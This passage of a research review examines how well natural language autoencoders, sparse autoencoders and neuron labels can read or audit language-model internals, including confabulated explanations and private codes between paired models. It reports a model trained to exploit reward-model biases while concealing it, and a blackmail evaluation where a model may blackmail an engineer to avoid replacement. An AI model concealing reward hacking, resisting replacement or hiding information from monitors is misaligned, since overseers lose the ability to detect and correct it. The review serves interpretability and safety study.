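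This supports the view that different models represent much of the same information in similar ways, so a small model can read a large one after some translation. The translation seems essential. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations without a separate adapter, its accuracy on the factual questions was about 8%, compared with 64% for Llama reading its own. Li, Guo and colleagues' matrix is arguably better evidence for shared representations than the adapters in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, because a single matrix can do little more than rotate and stretch the activations. The adapters have around 240 million parameters and could learn a much more complicated conversion.

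However, every question put to the 4-billion-parameter model was about the input text, such as its gist or a person's profession, and no text was longer than 64 tokens. The model was also first trained to rebuild the text from the activation. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can recover information about a larger model's input, but it doesn't test whether the small model can report what the larger one inferred from that input.

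That is where a gap in knowledge would matter most. If a large model has learned a mathematical idea that the small model lacks, the small model may give the closest description it has learned, such as "a step in an algebra problem". The 0% score on fantasy people is an extreme case of this. A more knowledgeable explaining model can make the opposite error, adding facts and inferences that the subject model never had.

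Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest telling these cases apart by collecting inputs on which the two models give different answers. If the explaining model changes its answer to match the subject model's when it receives the activations, it is probably reading them.

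## Does rebuilding an activation from text show that the text is true?

Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, and researchers know few such answers about a model's internal states. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need these answers. Its first model describes an activation in text, its second model rebuilds the activation from that description, and the training signal is how closely the result matches the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Chalnev had independently published much the same idea two months earlier in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, warning that the descriptions were mostly plausible guesses about the surrounding text.

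A description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be incorrect. The evidence so far indicates that NLA explanations carry a lot of real information but that most of their specific claims are false.

### How the two models learn

Both models start as copies of the subject model. The first, the verbaliser, receives a prompt to describe the activation, which is inserted at a placeholder, and writes four or five short snippets. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the subject model's layers up to the one under study. It takes the snippets as input and outputs a list of numbers as long as the original activation.

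If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat h$ is the rebuilt one, training tries to minimise the average squared distance $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output $\bar h$, regardless of the text, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

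Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) from a text about Texas and (0, 1) from a text about football. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to that average is 0.5. If the reconstructor turns "Texas" into (0.8, 0.2) and "football" into (0.2, 0.8), each squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.08/0.5, or 0.84.

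Without further training, copies of the subject model cannot do this task, and the verbaliser writes nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and lists the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser then learns to produce Claude's list from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Claude isn't given the activation, so its lists are guesses based on the text. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

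The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write explanations like those that led to the smallest reconstruction errors. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

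### Why false sentences can score well

In the example with two activations, suppose the verbaliser writes "football" for the Texas activation and "Texas" for the football one. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it returns the same numbers as before, so the FVE is still 0.84, although both descriptions are now false.

The same trick works for any number of activations. If the verbaliser uses any reversible rule to replace each text with a different one, and the reconstructor reverses the rule, the loss doesn't change. The objective therefore cannot distinguish a pair of models that uses a code from a pair whose texts accurately describe the activations. Šekrst and Geld compare the problem to a model's written reasoning, which people also tend to read as a report of the process it accompanies.

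The warm start gives both models ordinary English to begin with, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from it. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. But these precautions only keep the text close to Claude's style of guessing, and the training never checks whether the text is true.

### Recovering facts, and changing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations on information they could expect an activation to contain, such as properties of the input text. Scores on all five tests improved as FVE increased, although some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on a set of classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a model that only read the input would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores are more useful for comparing NLAs than for showing that an NLA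 reveals anything hidden.

Other tests look for information that the text doesn't state. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that each conceal a secret word. They applied an NLA to the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of them. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes testing whether an NLA reveals the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. A language model may well use the writer's native language to predict the next word, but developers probably never trained it to name that language.

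The best-known evidence comes from a couplet in which Claude Opus 4.6 follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break, before Claude has written any of the second line, already mentions a rabbit many times. The researchers edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, subtracted the original's activation from the edited one's, and added the difference to Claude's own activation at the line break. When they added a large enough multiple of this difference, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

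The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Still, the result is good evidence that the rabbit in the explanation corresponds to something that influences what Claude writes. It is not evidence for the rest of the explanation, which quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt.

A second experiment addresses the concern that adding "mouse" to an activation only makes the word "mouse" more likely. Claude's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, Claude nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the activation, Claude gave odd numbers more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit didn't name the answer, so it seems to have changed how Claude understood the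 situation. But Claude's original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### How many of the claims are false?

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and checked them against the text, making occasional mistakes. About 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity, such as a person, and 24% of those that gave a detail, such as a quotation. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, when a passage is about a dynasty, an explanation might identify the dynasty but name a king the passage never mentions.

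The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models seem to do worse. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation from an NLA for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". It conveyed that the text was giving somebody's real name, and perhaps part of how the name ended, but every name was wrong.

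These percentages make the NLAs look somewhat less accurate than they are, because a claim counts as unsupported if the text doesn't state or imply it. Some unsupported claims, such as invented surnames, are real errors, but "The model plans to rhyme with 'rabbit'" would count as unsupported even if it were true.

The same explanations were still useful. A judge model that read only an explanation picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also ran a harder test with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". After the warm start, the judge typically assigned the right answer two or three times as much probability when it had the explanation of the right text as when it had the explanation of the similar one. Within the first few hundred updates of reinforcement learning, this ratio rose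 to between three and eleven. So the explanations were gaining details specific to each text, not only a better description of its topic.

Researchers disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models and found that false or unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as the FVE rose. The results may differ because of the models or the training. *Some observations about NLA explanations* points out that Claude is more capable than the open models, and that Anthropic used an unpublished reinforcement learning method for the Claude NLAs. Neither study suggests that better reconstruction gradually removes false claims.

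### An NLA that started from falsehoods

An experiment cited by Lek and colleagues tested how much an NLA depends on Claude's initial guesses. The researchers repeated Anthropic's recipe on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the instructions to Claude. For one NLA, they told Claude to write statements related to the text but entirely false. Given an advert for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the input text.

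| Text used for the warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Claude's deliberate falsehoods | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs differ by only 0.02 in FVE, but one makes about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Someone who saw only the FVE would have no reason to distrust the NLA that started from falsehoods. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less truthful, which agrees with what Lek and colleagues found.

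In a follow-up, one of the researchers used a warm start that taught the verbaliser to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. The resulting NLA wrote loose imitations of its input and reached an FVE of 0.67. Evidently, very different kinds of text can rebuild an activation about equally well.

The same team found that training does remove some kinds of bad text. They added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's guesses, and the verbaliser learned to write it every time. The sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into all its guesses, mentions of the city fell to 0.6% of explanations within 200 steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart, but training may leave in a false sentence that changes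 with the activation, because it can help the reconstructor do so.

An NLA may be able to reach 0.68 even when nearly everything it writes is false because a small amount of truth is enough. Even when told to lie, Claude almost always quoted the text's last word correctly. The last paragraph of an explanation, which describes the final token, seems to matter most for reconstruction. When the team trained an NLA to write only that paragraph, it still reached 0.67. Another possibility, compatible with the first, is that the falsehoods vary with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor can learn what each kind of falsehood indicates.

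Qwen2.5-7B is small and old, and the team used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's standard set-up for that model, so the percentages are a poor guide to NLAs for Claude. But the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, and made far more plausible claims, which is another sign that a high FVE is weak evidence that the text is true.

### Changing one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. A language model changed one specific claim in an explanation to a false alternative and left the rest unchanged. The reconstructor then rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and Dingeto counted the claim as "grounded" if the reconstruction became noticeably worse.

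Dingeto applied this to 1,517 claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations as a whole scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 2.1% of the claims (about 32) were grounded. The figure was 4.2% with a more lenient threshold and 1.6% with a stricter one.

The true share of grounded claims is probably higher, because the reconstructor often fails to react to information that is in the activation. In a control where the activation was sure to contain a topic, the method detected it only 28% of the time. If the method were equally insensitive to specific claims, the true share would be around 7 or 8%. The measured share also depends heavily on the quality of the edits. Another model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding text as well, which inflated the share about sevenfold.

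This is partly because many details aren't in the activation, at least in a form that a simple probe can read. Dingeto's probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic. The verbaliser has to write something, and making up the details barely changes the score.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found the same insensitivity with a different test. An NLA's explanation of an activation fitted it better than explanations of other activations did in all 320 comparisons. But when a rival explanation differed from the original in a single claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", the original fitted better only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish statistically from guessing with 35 conversations. The false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase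 that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

Denamganaï's test has a weakness, which is that it treats the NLA's original explanation as true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from a released Qwen NLA were unsupported or contradicted, so many of the comparisons may have been between two false claims. The result is therefore better evidence that changing a single claim hardly affects the reconstruction than that the reconstructor cannot distinguish true claims from false ones.

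Specific claims affect the reconstruction much more when they are all changed together. In a separate experiment on Anthropic's released NLAs, a researcher replaced every name, number and quotation in an explanation with another of the same kind, and the FVE fell by 0.39. Replacing the topics and styles but keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.10. This fits with Denamganaï's estimate that it takes about 62 changed tokens to move the reconstruction as far as its normal error. It also suggests that false details can help the reconstruction. The name of the wrong Korean king still indicates that the text is about Korean history, probably more precisely than a vague phrase would.

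### Words that only the paired model can decode

If false words can carry information, the two models might develop a private code, in which words carry information to the reconstructor that no human reader would guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by changing the explanations' wording but not their meaning: they paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training, so they found little evidence of a code.

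Dingeto ran similar tests on the released Qwen NLA:

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

Denamganaï had a model from outside the pair paraphrase the explanations. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way towards the explanation of a different activation. One rewrite in twenty moved it more than 25% of the way, and Denamganaï could not identify those rewrites by reading them. Still, the reconstructor seems mostly to read the explanations as ordinary English.

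In artificial settings, however, Dingeto found private codes every time. Dingeto trained small models on stories built from a template, so the true content of every activation was known. One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass. The verbaliser wrote that Mia was at the market carrying a mirror, and the explanation scored 0.94. The reconstructor was relying on the false words. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another false word lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing "Mia", the one correct detail, lowered it by only 0.01.

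To confirm that this was a code, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's output. Between 53% and 89% of the coded words had affected the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% affected the new one. The true claims kept their effect on the new reconstructor, so it was not simply worse. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

These results are more compatible with the paraphrase tests than they seem. A paraphrase preserves a sentence's meaning, even if that meaning is false. If "market" stands for a forest, a French translation would use "marché", and a reconstructor that can process both languages could decode it just as well. Paraphrase tests can therefore rule out codes that depend on particular wording, but not codes that depend on false meanings. Replacing the reconstructor is a better test for the second kind, and would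 be worth trying on the NLAs for Claude.

It is unclear how far the result from the stories carries over. The stories had only 6 to 20 possible words for each detail, which makes a fixed code easy to learn. In an NLA for Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, Dingeto found that 48% of the stated words affected the reconstruction but only 6% were true. This looks like the same problem outside the artificial stories, although Pythia-160M is still far smaller than any model in commercial use.

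### Reading for themes, and other remedies

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA explanations for their themes and distrusting individual details, which fits their figures. But a third of the thematic claims about the input were also wrong, and an auditor often needs a detail, such as whom the model intends to deceive. Themes are probably best treated as leads to check by other means, which is largely how the team used them.

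They also put more trust in claims that recur, because when they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. Checking for recurrence needs no new training and resembles asking an activation oracle the same question repeatedly. It would not catch mistakes that the verbaliser makes consistently, because the same verbaliser describes every token and neighbouring activations are similar. It is also slow, since each explanation can run to about 500 tokens.

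The reconstructor is a weak test of whether a claim is true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the difference too noisy to judge individual claims. The test is also easy to exploit. In Dingeto's experiments on Pythia, an adversary who chose the best-scoring false word could avoid about 87% of the penalty for a random false word.

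A more direct remedy is to reward true statements during training. The researcher who swapped the names and numbers tried this on an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, adding a reward for the share of an explanation's names and numbers that also appear in the source text. Over 800 steps, this share rose from 12% to 42%, while the FVE stayed at about 0.41 to 0.42. AI judges preferred the new explanations to the earlier ones 84% of the time. This suggests that the false details were unnecessary and that true ones can carry the same information.

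However, the reward counts only exact matches with the input, so a verbaliser can earn it by copying. That would push the NLA towards text inversion, and an auditor who has the input can already read the names in it. Dingeto tried rewarding claims that the reconstruction depends on, which doesn't require the source text. The reward rose because the verbaliser reorganised its sentences, but the share of grounded claims did not change. Picking the most truthful of five explanations lowered the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

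Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an activation could point left, right, up or down, and the correct explanation is "horizontal". The reconstructor's best single guess is halfway between left and right, which is also its best guess with no explanation, so the true statement gets no reward. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" rules out "up", so the explanation now gets a reward for partial information.

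This change reduced the share of false or unsupported claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B. The explanations remained about as useful on most tests, but most claims still had no support in the text. Dingeto concludes that training the subject model itself is better, so that chosen facts stay easy for a probe to read.

All of these remedies judge an explanation by the input text, because researchers can check the text directly. They can search a passage for the name "James", for example, but they can't look up whether the model suspects that it is being tested. For a claim like that, the most convincing check in this research is still to change the supposed thought and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rhyme.

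## Can a map be shown to leave nothing out?

The checks described so far test claims that a map makes. A researcher who doubts the label "ripe mangoes" can try it on new texts, and one who doubts the rabbit in an explanation of Claude's couplet can change it to a mouse. These checks cannot find something the map never mentions. This is a problem when a developer wants to claim that something is absent, for example that no part of a model plans to deceive its users. Nobody has shown this for a large language model, and current maps leave out too much to support it.

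### Safety by listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known version of this hope in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people, and thought that listing all of its features would be a big step towards that. A complete list would let them make a claim about every feature, not only those that turned up in tests. Researchers often call this idea enumerative safety.

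Finding a deception feature in a model would not by itself show that the model is deceptive, since it needs one to understand a crime novel. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected the useful claims to be about circuits, for example that no deception feature takes part in certain computations.

The argument works only if the list has no gaps. If a list of 30 million features covers 99.9% of the features in the model, about 30,000 are missing, and the dangerous one could be among them. Reading only a sample of the list creates a similar problem. A researcher who reads 300 randomly chosen labels and finds nothing harmful can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the features are harmful, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. In a list of 30 million, almost 300,000 features could still be harmful.

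Some behaviours may also have no corresponding feature to find. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions how heavily researchers should rely on the idea of features. In an older example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a programmer complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was a fair description of how the program played, but the program contained no such rule, and the habit came from other parts working together. A habit of misleading people could arise in the same way in a language model, and every feature on the model's list would look harmless.

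### How much do the dictionaries leave over?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been the main attempt to produce such a list. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, and no feature on its list accounts for the difference. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million features. They reported that each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

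Engels, Riggs and Tegmark studied this remainder in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They found that larger dictionaries mostly struggled with the same passages as smaller ones. Larger dictionaries should do much better on those passages if the remainder consisted only of features that a small dictionary had no room for. A simple linear formula applied to the original activation could predict about half of the remainder. The other half seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, and SAEs trained on it did worse. It still caused a proportional share of the damage to the model's performance when the researchers replaced the real activations with the SAE's version.

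Variance is a poor guide to importance, since a small part of an activation can determine the model's answer. A more direct test is to run the model on the SAE's output and measure how much worse it gets at predicting text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Researchers who study circuits of SAE features need SAEs at several layers, which could make the model's predictions even worse.

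The usual way of reporting this damage made it look small. Suppose a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is 2.0, and rises to 2.3 with an SAE inserted and to 12 with that layer's activations set to zero. By the common "loss recovered" measure, the SAE scores (12 − 2.3) / (12 − 2.0), or 97%. But most of the training compute goes into lowering the loss by the last few tenths of a point. Leo Gao, who had trained SAEs at OpenAI, agreed in a reply to Bushnaq that such percentages are misleadingly high. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also agreed with the point, but warned that converting a loss into an amount of compute is difficult.

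These figures are about two years old and describe older models and SAEs, so I don't expect the exact sizes to hold today. But the remainder has not disappeared. Lindsey and colleagues had to include error terms for it in their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Free-text readings leave a remainder too. The text from the natural language autoencoders (NLAs) that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

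### Concepts without a feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The more often a concept appeared in the training text, the more likely it was to have its own feature. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million, because about 65% of its 34 million features never fired.

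An SAE's output can contain information that has no feature of its own. Features for London, local government and a nearby place might together indicate a particular borough, but someone searching the labels for that borough would not find it.

The concepts that worry auditors may well be rare. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned from made-up research documents about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the preferences and conceal that it was doing so. An SAE trained on ordinary text revealed features for individual preferences, including the one for chocolate, but no feature for the idea that connected them, that reward models have known biases.

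An NLA trained on the same kind of text did mention this idea, and sometimes named the fictional study, but it read a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific preferences but not reward models. An auditor who mapped only the later layer would have missed the motive, even with a method capable of finding it.

A feature can also fail to fire on cases that its label covers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a feature that seemed to fire on words beginning with S but did not fire on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead. The label "words beginning with S" would look right on most test words, and an auditor who relied on it would miss the exception.

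### Two dictionaries for one model

If SAEs found a model's real parts, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% were shared between different starts. An older type of SAE was more consistent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not an exhaustive list of the features a model uses.

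What a dictionary leaves out also depends on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, so it had been missing something. Others only captured information that its existing features already covered. They also found that many features in a large dictionary could be broken down into simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein could be split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

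This makes it hard to say what a complete list would contain. A dictionary without an Einstein feature may lack the concept, or it may already have other features that together represent him.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises a problem for any list that gives one label to each direction. Hewitt trained a single vector that pushes a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each produce one behaviour when applied alone but an unrelated behaviour when added together. If a model's own features work like this, a complete list would also have to cover strengths and combinations, and 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs.

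Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the experiment shows that a model can respond to directions in this way, but not whether or how often it does so on ordinary text. Hewitt acknowledges that linear methods often work well in practice.

### Reading 50 tokens of an answer

Even a perfect method would miss things if researchers applied it to only part of what a model does. NLAs are slow, so researchers often run them on a sample of tokens. Suppose that a model's answer is 5,000 tokens long and that it suspects it is being tested during one passage of 20 tokens. If a researcher reads the NLA's explanations at 50 random tokens, the chance of missing the passage is:

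$$\left(1 - \frac{20}{5000}\right)^{50} \approx 0.82$$

The researcher would miss it about 82% of the time. Lowering that to 5% would take about 700 random tokens. Reading every twentieth token, 250 in all, works better here because it is certain to hit the passage. Reading all 5,000 could mean reading up to 2.5 million tokens of explanation, since each explanation can be nearly 500 tokens long.

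Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grader found suspicion in any of the explanations. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, while Claude's own writing showed suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on only one.

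In the blackmail evaluation, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. The evaluation tests whether Claude will use the affair to blackmail him. Claude wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA method detected it. The researchers think this is because the responses were thousands of tokens long and the written suspicion took up only a small part of them.

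Reading more tokens would not have solved the whole problem. The researchers found that the NLA's explanations did not mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where it was written. The calculation above is optimistic because it assumes that reading any token in the passage is enough. If the suspicion showed up at only half of the 20 tokens, the chance of missing it would be about 90%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often a model is suspicious.

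Some methods also leave out part of the model by design. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) found that models have a small set of representations that they can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The paper's tool, the J-lens, picks out the concepts a model is poised to put into words. It may be the right tool for finding a deliberate plan, but a harmful habit could be part of the automatic processing, where the J-lens probably would not show it.

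### Neurons as a ready-made list

Since these SAE results, several groups have gone back to neurons. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so a list of them doesn't depend on a random initialization or a chosen dictionary size. The list leaves nothing out of the MLP layers, though it doesn't cover the attention layers. One objection to using neurons was that they seemed a less sparse set of units than SAE features, but Arora and colleagues found that they are as sparse. The other objection was that most neurons seemed impossible to label.

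Cammarata argues that this was a misreading. The neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts came from Inception v1, an early image model whose design made its later layers overflow. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data, made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

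Cammarata thinks most of the apparent confusion in language models comes from neurons that began detecting related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Anyone who hasn't seen how the neuron developed would think its triggers were unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures depend on the threshold. For example, the *Titanic* neuron also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines of the period. Cammarata treats the 90% figure as a rough guide and doesn't think much depends on the exact number.

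The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which research agents had written after running experiments. Given a description, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that made the neuron fire. Random text is an easy comparison because it contains few near misses. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage the method could have repaired. They found that neurons have most of their effect when they fire very strongly, and that weaker firings are harder to describe. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

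Anthropic's findings from November 2026 support part of this. Shone and Dunlap showed that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers, so researchers may be able to describe neurons from different layers in the same terms. Each fact was spread over many neurons, but these neurons mostly represented concepts related to it.

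Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which makes it hard to show that a fact is absent. If a researcher switches off the neurons on a map and the model still answers correctly, the map has missed another route to the fact. Even if the model stops answering correctly, it may still contain the fact. In their second post, they studied models that had been through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

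There is also evidence against using neurons to explain models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in the image classifier AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and less understandable than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet dates from 2012, so this fits Cammarata's view that older designs produced messier neurons. Even so, results about neurons in one model may not hold in another.

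### How 90% and "less than 0.01%" can both be defended

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports three critics' views. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

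Cammarata's percentage is the share of neuron poles whose main job somebody can name, whereas Hilton's is about how much of a model's workings people understand, and should probably be read as "almost nothing" rather than as a measurement. People could name the main job of nearly every neuron pole and still not understand how the model works, just as someone could know the job title of nearly everyone at a large company without knowing why it cancelled a product or whether anyone was stealing from it.

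Labels that are each likely to be good can still add up to a poor explanation. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of 20 neurons, and each label has a 90% chance of being good enough for its step. If the errors are independent, the whole chain has a 0.9^20, or about 12%, chance of being right. This may be too pessimistic, because real computations have backup routes and researchers can check a chain by experiment. But Tigges and colleagues kept 320 neurons active in each layer for each token, many more than the 20 assumed here.

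The numbers are also less favourable in larger models. inneratom-ai points out that the Goodfire paper's sparsity figures all come from one model. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, although the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. A researcher interested in how clean the model is might emphasise the falling share, but anyone explaining a whole answer has to deal with the growing number of neurons.

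A small rise in average loss can also hide a rare failure. The 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues measured after discarding weak activations would be 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2.0. If the model does something dangerous on one token in a million, and discarding the weak activations raises the loss on that token by 10, the average rises by only 0.00001. The 2.9% rise could therefore include thousands of such failures. The neurons that matter may fire strongly enough on those tokens to be kept, but we can't determine this from the average.

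testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a related criticism. Part of the original purpose of reverse engineering models was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had expected. Labels that work on a large sample of ordinary text may not work in those situations, so the choice of prompts matters as much as the score. This seems to me the strongest reason for caution about the 90% figure, because it would apply even if every label were correct on the text that researchers had used.

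Nanda's reaction is unsurprising, because his own team has changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Google DeepMind team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey describes a similar move at Anthropic. Neither team needs a complete map for this kind of work. Better labels for neurons could help both teams, but would not make a claim that something is absent from a model any more secure.

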